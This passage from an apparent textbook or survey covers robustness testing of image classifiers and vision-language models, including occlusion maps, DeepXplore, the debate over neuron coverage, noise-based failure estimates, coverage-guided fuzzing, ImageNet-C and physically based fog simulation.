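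They also tested an earlier remedy that guarantees the same prediction after any whole-pixel cyclic shift. That model's accuracy was 81.3% both with and without the grid of whole-pixel shifts, so a tester using this grid would have found no weakness. Over a grid that included half-pixel shifts, its accuracy fell to 78.2%.

A network that resists one transformation may not resist another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that design changes that protected convolutional networks against shifts did not protect them against rotation or scaling. The filters in these networks respond to edges at particular orientations, so rotating the image changes their response.

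Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common image defects, presumably because their huge training sets contain many defective images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and found that some transformations reduced accuracy far more than others. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the strongest darkening reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points across nine models. The mildest glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by moving pixels within small neighbourhoods, reduced it by an average of 8.1 points.

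A stronger setting did not always lower scores more. For the three Qwen models in this comparison, glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one, so testing only the strongest setting would have underestimated the problem. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that displaced pixels disturb the small patches these models divide an image into, while darkening leaves the layout of each patch intact. They describe the models as spatially fragile, though plain rotation was not among the five most harmful graded changes on MMBench for any of the nine models.

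Turning the images upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1. Some of the lost points may be errors of the oracle, as with the rotated 6, because the questions and expected answers stayed the same. Flipping a picture changes the right answer to a question about what is at the top, and inverting its colours changes the right answer to a question about colour.

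Models can also tolerate a rotation without being able to recognise it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the internal features that several current image encoders compute for an image and its rotated copy, and found them very similar for angles of up to 30 degrees. This similarity suits a classifier, which should give the same answer for both images, but other tasks depend on the angle. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The correct answer is the angle applied, so the oracle can check every variant. This works only if the rotation is visible, and a tabletop seen from above looks much the same whichever way it is turned. One annotator therefore screened the photographs, and three people took the test on the doubtful ones. *RotBench* excludes any photograph that two or more of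 them got wrong.

The human evaluators averaged above 97% at every angle. On the larger set of 300 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99% on upright images and 93% on upside-down ones, but 69% at 90 degrees and 19% at 270. On a smaller set of 50 photographs, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also could not reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. Training a model further on rotated images improved its recognition of upside-down photographs, but whenever it got better at 90 degrees, it got worse at 270.

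## Covering parts of an image

Darkening and rotation alter the whole picture. Covering part of it, known as occlusion, replaces some pixels and leaves the others exactly as they were. It imitates ordinary mishaps, such as a lorry parked in front of a road sign or a leaf stuck to a camera lens. As a parameterised transformation, it has settings for the position, size and shape of the cover and for its fill, which can be a plain colour, noise or a piece of another photograph. For a region R and a colour c, the new image is

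x'(u, v) = c if (u, v) lies in R, and x(u, v) otherwise.

A rectangle of h by w pixels fits inside an image of H by W pixels in (H − h + 1)(W − w + 1) positions. A 5 by 5 patch therefore has 24² = 576 positions in an MNIST digit, and a 50 by 50 patch has 175² = 30,625 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A computer that classifies a thousand images a second can try all 30,625 in about half a minute. With a single patch of fixed size and fill, the tester can check every position and so miss no failures.

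The number of possible placements grows quickly with the number of patches. Two 50 by 50 patches can be placed in the photograph in about 469 million ways, which would take more than five days to test at the same speed. Three can be placed in 4.8 trillion ways, which would take 150 years. Moving the patches ten pixels at a time reduces this to 324 placements for one patch and 52,326 for two. This usually loses little, because a patch shifted sideways by ten pixels still covers 80% of the same area. With more than two patches, the tester has to sample positions at random or guide the search with a fitness function.

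### Occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier recognised an object itself or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A plot of these probabilities is called an occlusion map, and its low values mark the places where covering the image lowers that probability most.

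Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 0.95 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Covering part of the grass with the patch lowers the score to 0.94, while covering the dog's face lowers it to 0.30, and "cat" then scores higher. The changed prediction is a possible failure, but the map of scores looks reasonable because a face is good evidence of a dog. If covering the grass lowered the score most, the tester would have reason to try photographs of dogs on beaches and carpets.

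A network may rely on parts of an image even if its score stays high wherever the patch is placed. If either headlight is enough for it to recognise a car, covering one of them changes nothing, and a map made with one patch will show neither as important. A patch smaller than a feature can also fail to show that the feature matters, because the part left uncovered may be enough for the network to recognise the object.

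### The effect of the fill

A patch removes part of the picture and also adds something to it. In MNIST, where black is the background, a black patch erases ink and a white one adds it. A black patch over the lower left of an 8 can leave a 9. In a photograph, a plain square adds four sharp, straight edges and a block of colour that the network may take for an object. A drop in the score can come from these additions as well as from the missing content. Engstrom and colleagues had the same problem with the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

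Training with Cutout, a method that replaces parts of training images with grey boxes, can hide the artefact. A network trained this way may handle a grey test patch well and still fail when a lamp post covers part of an object. The tester can repeat the map with patches of grey, noise and heavily blurred content. A drop that appears with all three probably comes from what the patch hides.

### How DeepXplore chooses what to change

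*DeepXplore* covers images by following a gradient instead of trying positions in turn. It needs several networks for the same task and starts from a seed that all of them place in the same class c. The program picks one network, j, at random and one neuron, n, that no test has activated so far. It then changes the image to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), summed over every network k except j.

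F_k(x)[c] is network k's score for class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms reward disagreement between the networks, and the third rewards neuron coverage. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to weight these aims. When the predictions differ, the program saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves to the next seed. It stops once the tests have activated a chosen share of the neurons.

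The raw gradient G has a separate value for every pixel, and following it would produce the kind of faint noise that adversarial attacks use. *DeepXplore* therefore restricts each step in one of three ways:

- For lighting, it averages G over all pixels and uses only the sign of the average. If it is positive, every pixel gets brighter by the same amount, and if it is negative, every pixel gets darker.
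- For a single rectangle, it applies G inside an m by n region and leaves the rest of the image alone. The region can be anywhere.
- For dirt on the lens, it picks a tiny square at each step and darkens it, or skips it if the average of G there is positive. Dark spots build up over many steps.

A tester could produce much the same images as the lighting rule by trying a list of brightness levels, without access to the weights. The rectangle rule is less like a real obstruction than it sounds. The search changes each pixel inside the rectangle according to that pixel's own gradient, which fills the rectangle with an optimized pattern. A network may fail because of this pattern even if it would have handled a plain cover in the same place correctly.

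The experiments used three networks for each of five datasets, two of which contain files instead of images. The search started from 2,000 seeds for each network, and the table gives the number of inputs it found on which the networks disagreed.

| Dataset | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
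| Udacity driving images | three versions of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files, harmless or malicious | three small networks | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps, harmless or malicious | three small networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

All of *DeepXplore*'s image counts come from the lighting rule. The paper shows example failures for rectangles and spots but does not count them, so it gives no evidence of how often covering part of an image causes an error. The lighting rule limits the total change only by the range of pixel values, so it could make a photograph nearly black, and a disagreement over such an image would reveal little about either network.

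The search works less well on similar networks. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two copies of LeNet-1 whose training data differed by one image. When the training data differed by 10,000 images, it found a disagreement after 257 steps on average.

Adding 100 of the generated images, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to the MNIST training set improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding 100 random or adversarial images.

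### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* also introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. It adapted the measure from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Tests can't reveal a mistake in a line they never run. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any input runs all the code. Ten random inputs ran every line for each of the fifteen networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons in any of them.

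For a test set T, a network with neurons N and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the neuron to be active for every x, which contradicts the definition in its text.) If a picture of a car activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 5/8. If a picture of a face then activates two of the remaining three, it rises to 7/8.

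With test sets of equal size, *DeepXplore*'s images covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial ones, as expected from a search that rewarded coverage. To show that coverage is useful, *DeepXplore* compared the neurons that pairs of digits activated in LeNet-5. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Coverage therefore reflects some of the variety in a test set.

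*DeepXplore*'s second argument is weaker. In three runs on MNIST, rewarding coverage raised it by little more than one percentage point, while the average pixel distance between the generated images and their seeds rose by 7% to 30%. *DeepXplore* calls this distance "diversity", but images can be far from their seeds and still all expose the same fault. The runs that rewarded coverage also found about 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

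Full coverage is also easy to reach, so it probably doesn't show that a network has been thoroughly tested. Starting from nine seeds, the tool took about seven seconds to activate every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the MNIST networks.

### The case against coverage, and the replies

The short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely due to the adversarial search that produced the images. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the link between coverage and faults on a much larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards evenly spread neuron activity, which raises coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced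 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set, using 64 comparisons for each quality.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause a wrong output | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, by automatic scores | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
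| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The result also depended on the threshold. Averaged over the eight networks, the unaltered images covered 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

Part of the negative correlation may come from the experiment's design. The attack optimized for both coverage and wrong outputs, and a search with two aims will often do worse at each. Its average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage increased. Even so, this strengthens the case against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, which is what Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about, though they do not claim that the measure is useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of other critical work, also found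 that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones.

Supporters of coverage have mostly replied with better measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, had already proposed weighing the parts of a network by their importance. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues objected that a threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output, and that neurons in a layer do not act independently. They proposed Neural Coverage, which measures how widely a layer's outputs vary and how they vary together.

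*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this repair has its own faults. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the extra tests reduce coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the ImageNet test set changed the score by up to 10.4%. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total for every network, although the measure is supposed to reflect all the layers.

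Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend the general idea of coverage. They argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, because a test set made only of unusual cases may expose many faults but leave ordinary behaviour untested. They also point out that studies of coverage have mostly counted adversarial examples as the faults, and suggest using real mistakes or ones that researchers have deliberately built into networks instead. This is a fair criticism of the experiments on both sides. But by separating coverage from finding faults, Kim and colleagues concede the main point, that a high coverage figure does not show that a tester has found failures.

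These measures are still used despite the criticism. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six kinds of coverage to help developers judge whether they have tested enough, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still builds on the comparison with lines of code. On the present evidence, high coverage is a poor reason to stop testing, though low coverage can suggest that a test set is too uniform.

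### Real obstacles and vision transformers

Real obstacles have their own shapes and textures, and they often belong in the scene. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) note that earlier comparisons relied mostly on artificial covers and old networks. One such study used 500 images of vehicles and found that people recognised heavily covered objects far better than networks did. Kassaw and colleagues cut 88,000 pictures of objects in 23 classes from videos in which other things naturally blocked the view, and had 20 people classify some of them.

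Newer convolutional networks did better on the covered objects than older ones, and vision transformers did better still, only modestly worse than people. Under diffuse occlusion, where the object shows through the holes in a fence or between leaves, the networks were much less accurate than people, especially the convolutional ones. A tester who only slides a solid square over the image would miss this weakness. The scattered spots in *DeepXplore* are more like diffuse occlusion.

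*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar difference between architectures in versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Transformers were substantially more accurate than convolutional networks when the covering was dispersed over the image. The paper attributes this to the fact that a convolutional network begins by combining neighbouring pixels, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the image from its first layers and so combine the fragments that remain visible. This is plausible, but the way a model was trained also affected the result in the experiments. Training only a new final layer on top of a trained network did not restore details that the earlier layers had discarded.

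One way to train for occlusion is to cover random patches of the training images. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) did this for a network that estimates an object's orientation, then tested it with realistic obstacles. The network beat the competing methods when 20–40% of the object was hidden, came within half a point of the best at 40–60%, and fell behind at 60–80%. The methods also differed in image resolution and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patches.

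### When the answer is no longer visible

Any classifier must lose accuracy if enough of the object disappears, and Kassaw and colleagues therefore ask whether a network loses more than it has to. The area of the patch is a poor guide to this. A 50 by 50 patch always covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, but it may hide only sky or the whole of a small dog. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a set of 2,000 simulated tasks for robots, instead measures the share of the relevant object that is out of sight:

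S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full,

where A_full is the area the object would occupy in the image with nothing in front of it, and A_visible is the area that remains visible.

Even with this measure, we cannot tell whether enough remains visible to determine the correct answer. An elephant is still recognisable with 80% of its body behind a wall if the trunk shows. But a small sticker over the first digit of a speed limit sign makes it impossible to tell 30 from 80, though nearly all of the sign is visible. The seed's label is then no longer a fair oracle, because a good network should spread its score over the possible limits and would choose the right one only by luck.

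Before counting failures, the tester should show the covered images to people who have not seen the originals, and exclude any they cannot identify. An occlusion map can help to choose which images to show, because the network's score for the correct class often falls most when the cover hides the evidence for that class.

For some tasks the tester must also decide what the network should do about the hidden part. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026) tested networks that outline polyps in medical images, with surgical instruments covering part of the polyp. A network can score well against the full outline by ignoring the instrument and drawing straight through it. The benchmark therefore scores the visible and hidden parts separately, and credits a network with inferring the hidden part only if it also outlines the visible part accurately. When instruments covered much of the polyp, only MedSAM2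 met that standard.

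## Random noise and graded corruptions

Random noise usually changes every pixel a little, so the whole image stays visible, whereas a patch hides one part and leaves the rest intact. The tester chooses only the type and strength of the noise. A random number generator determines the individual pixel changes, so one seed image can produce any number of different test images.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

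The formulas below use pixel values scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel:

x' = clip(x + σz)

Here z comes from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise imitates electrical fluctuations in a camera's sensor, which matter most in dim light, where the signal is weak. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore associate Gaussian noise with low-light photographs.

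Shot noise exists because light arrives in separate photons. If a pixel should receive 100 photons during an exposure, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution and typically misses by about 10, or 10%. A pixel that should receive 10,000 typically misses by about 100, which is only 1%. If κ is the number of photons that a fully white pixel would collect, the noisy value is

x' = clip(Poisson(κx) / κ),

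and a smaller κ imitates a shorter exposure or a darker scene. Unlike Gaussian noise, shot noise depends on the picture, and it leaves a perfectly black pixel black.

Impulse noise sets a few random pixels to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. It looks like scattered salt and pepper on a greyscale image and like coloured dots on a colour image. Bit errors in storage or transmission can cause it.

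### Failure rates and nearest failures

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise to a thousand copies of a correctly classified seed, and the network misclassifies ten. The tester can then estimate, without access to the weights, that the failure rate at that noise strength is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Unlike random noise, noise optimised against the network is used to find the failure nearest the seed image, however improbable. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient search that moves the image back whenever it gets further from the seed than the tester allows. A failure found this way gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one, because PGD may miss a closer failure.

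Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treat random noise and optimised search as two ways to measure the same failure region, the set of inputs the network gets wrong. Testing with random noise estimates the fraction of noisy versions of the seed that fall in this region, and an optimised search estimates how close the region comes to the seed.

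### From a failure rate to a distance

The two measurements are linked by a simple formula if the failure region is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from the seed to that boundary. Noise that moves the image parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the component pointing straight at it counts. In any single direction, that component is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. The network fails when it exceeds d, which happens with probability

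μ = Φ(−d/σ), so that d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

For a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest failure is at a distance of about 0.23. A typical noise vector in n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, or 2.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 12, 24 or 167 times as far from the seed as the nearest failure.

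The gap arises because random noise is spread over all directions, so its component along the one that matters has a length of only about 0.1, while optimised noise lies entirely along that direction. The bar that turned a 4 into a 9 in the earlier example has length √8, or about 2.8, the same as a typical random noise vector that would leave the 4 legible.

Many researchers were surprised that a highly accurate network could fail on images almost identical to its test images. Ford and colleagues argue that the failure rate in random noise implies such failures, even if the decision boundary has no unusual shape. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest failure that projected gradient descent (PGD) could find. Most results were close to the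 prediction for a flat boundary, where the failures fill a half-space.

The formula also shows how little a tester can rule out by sampling. At σ = 0.6, the nearest failure is more than 5 away only if the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody can draw enough samples to confirm a rate that low.

### Where the half-space assumption fails

If a digit classifier fails whenever the noise vector is longer than 2.96, about 1% of noisy copies still fail at σ = 0.1, but the nearest failure is now 2.96 away instead of 0.23. The formula can instead overestimate the distance when a small pocket of failures right beside the seed is so narrow that random noise almost never hits it.

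A weaker result holds for a failure region of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies fail, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. The inequality bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean seed. In the imagined classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.17 of a failure, which is below the limit of 0.23.

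Ford and colleagues also report an exception, an MNIST network trained on PGD attacks. It resisted small optimised changes better than an ordinary network, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Earlier work had found that this network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but stronger noise presumably pushes many pixels over the threshold.

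An estimate of the distance to one wrong class doesn't show how close the others are. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when they were corrupted with noise of σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong class, it found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

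Random noise is a poor way to find the nearest failure, but it can reveal that an optimised search has stopped working. Several published defences against adversarial attacks appeared to work only because they made the gradients useless to the attacker. Ford and colleagues tested these defences with Gaussian noise and found no improvement in robustness to the noise.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is software testers' name for running a program on randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any altered input that makes the program run new code, and alters it further. Since code coverage is no use for neural networks, Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, look instead for new patterns of activity inside the network. Their tool keeps a collection of images, the corpus, which at first contains only seeds, and repeats these steps:

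1. It picks an image from the corpus, favouring recent additions. Each unit of time since an image joined divides its chance of selection by about 2.7.
2. It adds white noise to the image and clips the result. The tester can also cap how far any pixel may move from its value in the original seed.
3. It runs the network and records some of its internal values, often just the class scores before softmax.
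4. It checks whether the output meets the tester's definition of a failure and, if so, saves the image as a test case.
5. It finds the most similar set of recorded values among those already stored. If the Euclidean distance to it is greater than a chosen limit L, the image joins the corpus.

Suppose L is 1 and the seed, a 4, has raw scores of 8.0 for "4" and 3.0 for "9". A noisy copy with scores of 7.8 and 3.1 is only 0.22 away, so the fuzzer discards it. Another copy, with scores of 7.2 and 3.8, is 1.13 away, so it joins the corpus. The fuzzer can then add noise to that copy and produce a third with scores of 6.3 and 4.6. Repeated steps like these can lead to a misclassification, but the fuzzer doesn't select for that. It would also keep a copy that the network scored more strongly as a 4, provided the scores were far enough from those already in the corpus.

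The fuzzer helps find failures that occur without warning. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately flawed formula that could produce "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. No image in MNIST triggered the fault. Gradients could not guide a search for it, because no ordinary output is closer to "not a number" than any other. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, whereas random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

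They also compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer found disagreements near 70% of the seeds it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. These disagreements are less serious than they sound, because two nearly identical networks will mostly disagree where the top two classes are almost tied. Many of the images are therefore probably near the decision boundary and may not be easy digits. The fuzzer could also change each pixel by up to 0.4, enough to draw a faint grey bar across the top of a 4.

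Because changes accumulate from one generation to the next, a fuzzer needs some protection against meaningless images. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) change brightness, contrast, blur and noise, and also apply geometric changes such as rotations and shifts. They allow only one geometric change in an image's line of descent, and their tool rejects an image unless the other changes either affect few pixels or change each pixel by a limited amount. Duan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, report that fuzzers still produce many candidates that expose no fault or have drifted from the seed's meaning. A coverage score may not reveal this drift. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) found that neuron coverage could not distinguish valid from invalid images made by other tools.

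Recent work has mainly made fuzzing faster. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, process many test problems at once and take larger steps where a pixel has a wider permitted range. They report up to 40 times as many inputs per second and four times as many failures as a fuzzer that handles one input at a time. Part of that gain comes from the choice of baseline, because TensorFuzz already ran the network on batches of images.

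### ImageNet-C

Random noise is one of several kinds of damage that photographs suffer. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the image, for a total of 75 test conditions. The corruptions are not adapted to the network being tested, so different laboratories can compare their results. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four others, including speckle noise and mud on the lens, for use during development.

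Since fog is harder than a change of brightness, an average of raw error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over s = 1, …, 5.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, to measure how much error the corruption adds.

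The two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose a corruption gives AlexNet an average error of 90% and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, an average of 72%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 72/90, or 80%. On clean images the two networks' errors are 43.5% and 23.9%, so the corruption adds 46.5 points for AlexNet and 48.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore 48.1/46.5, or 103%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%.

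The original results followed this pattern:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate from AlexNet to ResNet but hardly more resistant to corruption. The later designs in the table, though also old now, did improve on both measures. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but better on corrupted ones, so ranking networks by clean accuracy can be misleading.

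A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. It measures how often a model's prediction changes between neighbouring frames, a metamorphic test that needs no labels. When the image gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed 15.6% of the time.

### Corruption tests of vision-language models

Later benchmarks apply similar corruptions to models that answer questions about images. Their scores are not comparable with mCE, because the models can sometimes guess the answer from the question. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images to measure this, the models' accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points on MMBench but by only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions. A small loss under corruption on MMMU-Pro may therefore mean that the model made little use of the image.

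To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the drop in score caused by a corruption by the drop caused by removing the image. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the worst corruption on MMBench lowered the score by 26.3 points, or 55% of the 48.2 points lost when the image was removed. On MMMU-Pro it lowered the score by 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points lost without the image.

Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild corruptions lowered the MMBench score by at most one point, and severe noise and compression often had little effect. The worst settings, which resampled or distorted the image, lowered the score by up to 34 points. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Among three InternVL models, 9.8% of settings removed more than a tenth of the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 8.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 9.0% for the 14-billion-parameter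 model.

Corruption can also make a model's probabilities less reliable without lowering its accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities and compared the probabilities the models gave to every answer option. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on a blurred one may still answer correctly, but with much less confidence. Mild corruption sometimes even raised accuracy, because some wrong answers became right, while making the probabilities less reliable overall. The paper used 849 questions, chosen from 4,000 because corruption tended to change three small models' answers to them, so such reversals are probably rarer on ordinary questions.

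*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, and a study of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur. A tester cannot safely infer robustness or blur sensitivity from a model's general ability.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

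These benchmarks help predict failures in the field only if the synthetic corruptions resemble what real cameras produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world. But mCE gives all 15 types equal weight, even though motion blur matters far more than elastic stretching for a camera on a moving car.

Robustness to one synthetic corruption may not even carry over to another. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with mild Gaussian noise, which raised its average accuracy over the corruptions from 76.3% to 81.2%. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, however, its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 85.7% for the network trained without noise. This is indirect evidence about natural changes, but it is a good reason not to assume that higher average accuracy on synthetic corruptions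 will carry over to them.

Small details of image processing also affect accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with noise on the strongest Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images. The compressed files may be the more realistic test, since many cameras also compress a picture after the sensor has added noise.

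Real images can also have several kinds of damage at once. A photograph taken at night from a moving car, for example, is dark, noisy, blurred and compressed. Sui and colleagues apply one corruption at a time to make the cause of a failure easier to identify, but they acknowledge that mixed damage may be closer to some real uses.

ImageNet-C can also be too pessimistic. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that the benchmark treats every corruption as new to the network, even if the network meets it many times. For example, a camera with a scratched lens produces the same defect in every picture, and a system could adapt to it.

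Other natural shifts do not involve image quality. Saxena and colleagues mention two datasets that test them. ObjectNet changes viewpoints and backgrounds, and ImageNet-R replaces photographs with other renditions of the same objects. A good score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a network would recognise a chair lying on its side. To check whether synthetic corruptions are useful for a particular application, a tester can label a few hundred poor-quality pictures from the actual camera and see whether the same networks fail on these pictures and on the synthetic ones.

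## Fog, rain, snow and night

To imitate fog, rain or night in a photograph, a program needs the distance to each object, the positions of the light sources and the surface materials, none of which the photograph records directly. Thickening fog hides a distant lorry long before a nearby kerb, whereas a brightness filter changes both by the same amount. A wet road reflects headlights, and at night a street lamp lights little beyond the pavement below it. Some researchers estimate the missing information and then simulate the physics, while others train a generative model on pictures of bad weather.

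### The fog model

Fog scatters away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and also scatters daylight towards the camera. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard model of these two effects to add fog to clear-weather street photographs:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's clear-weather colour, A is the colour of the lit fog, and d is the distance in metres to the object the pixel shows. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the attenuation coefficient β sets how dense the fog is.

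With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 50 metres away has t = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, so it contributes 22% of its clear-weather light. An object at 10 metres contributes 74%, and one at 100 metres only 5%. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the road around it 0.5 and the fog 0.8. The difference between car and road shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22 at 10 metres and to 0.07 at 50 metres. At any one distance, the model simply changes contrast and brightness. The size of the change depends on each pixel's distance, so no single adjustment to the whole image can reproduce it.

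Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β, so a β of 0.03 means a visibility of 100 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of each scene, with β ranging from 0.005 (600 metres) to 0.06 (50 metres).

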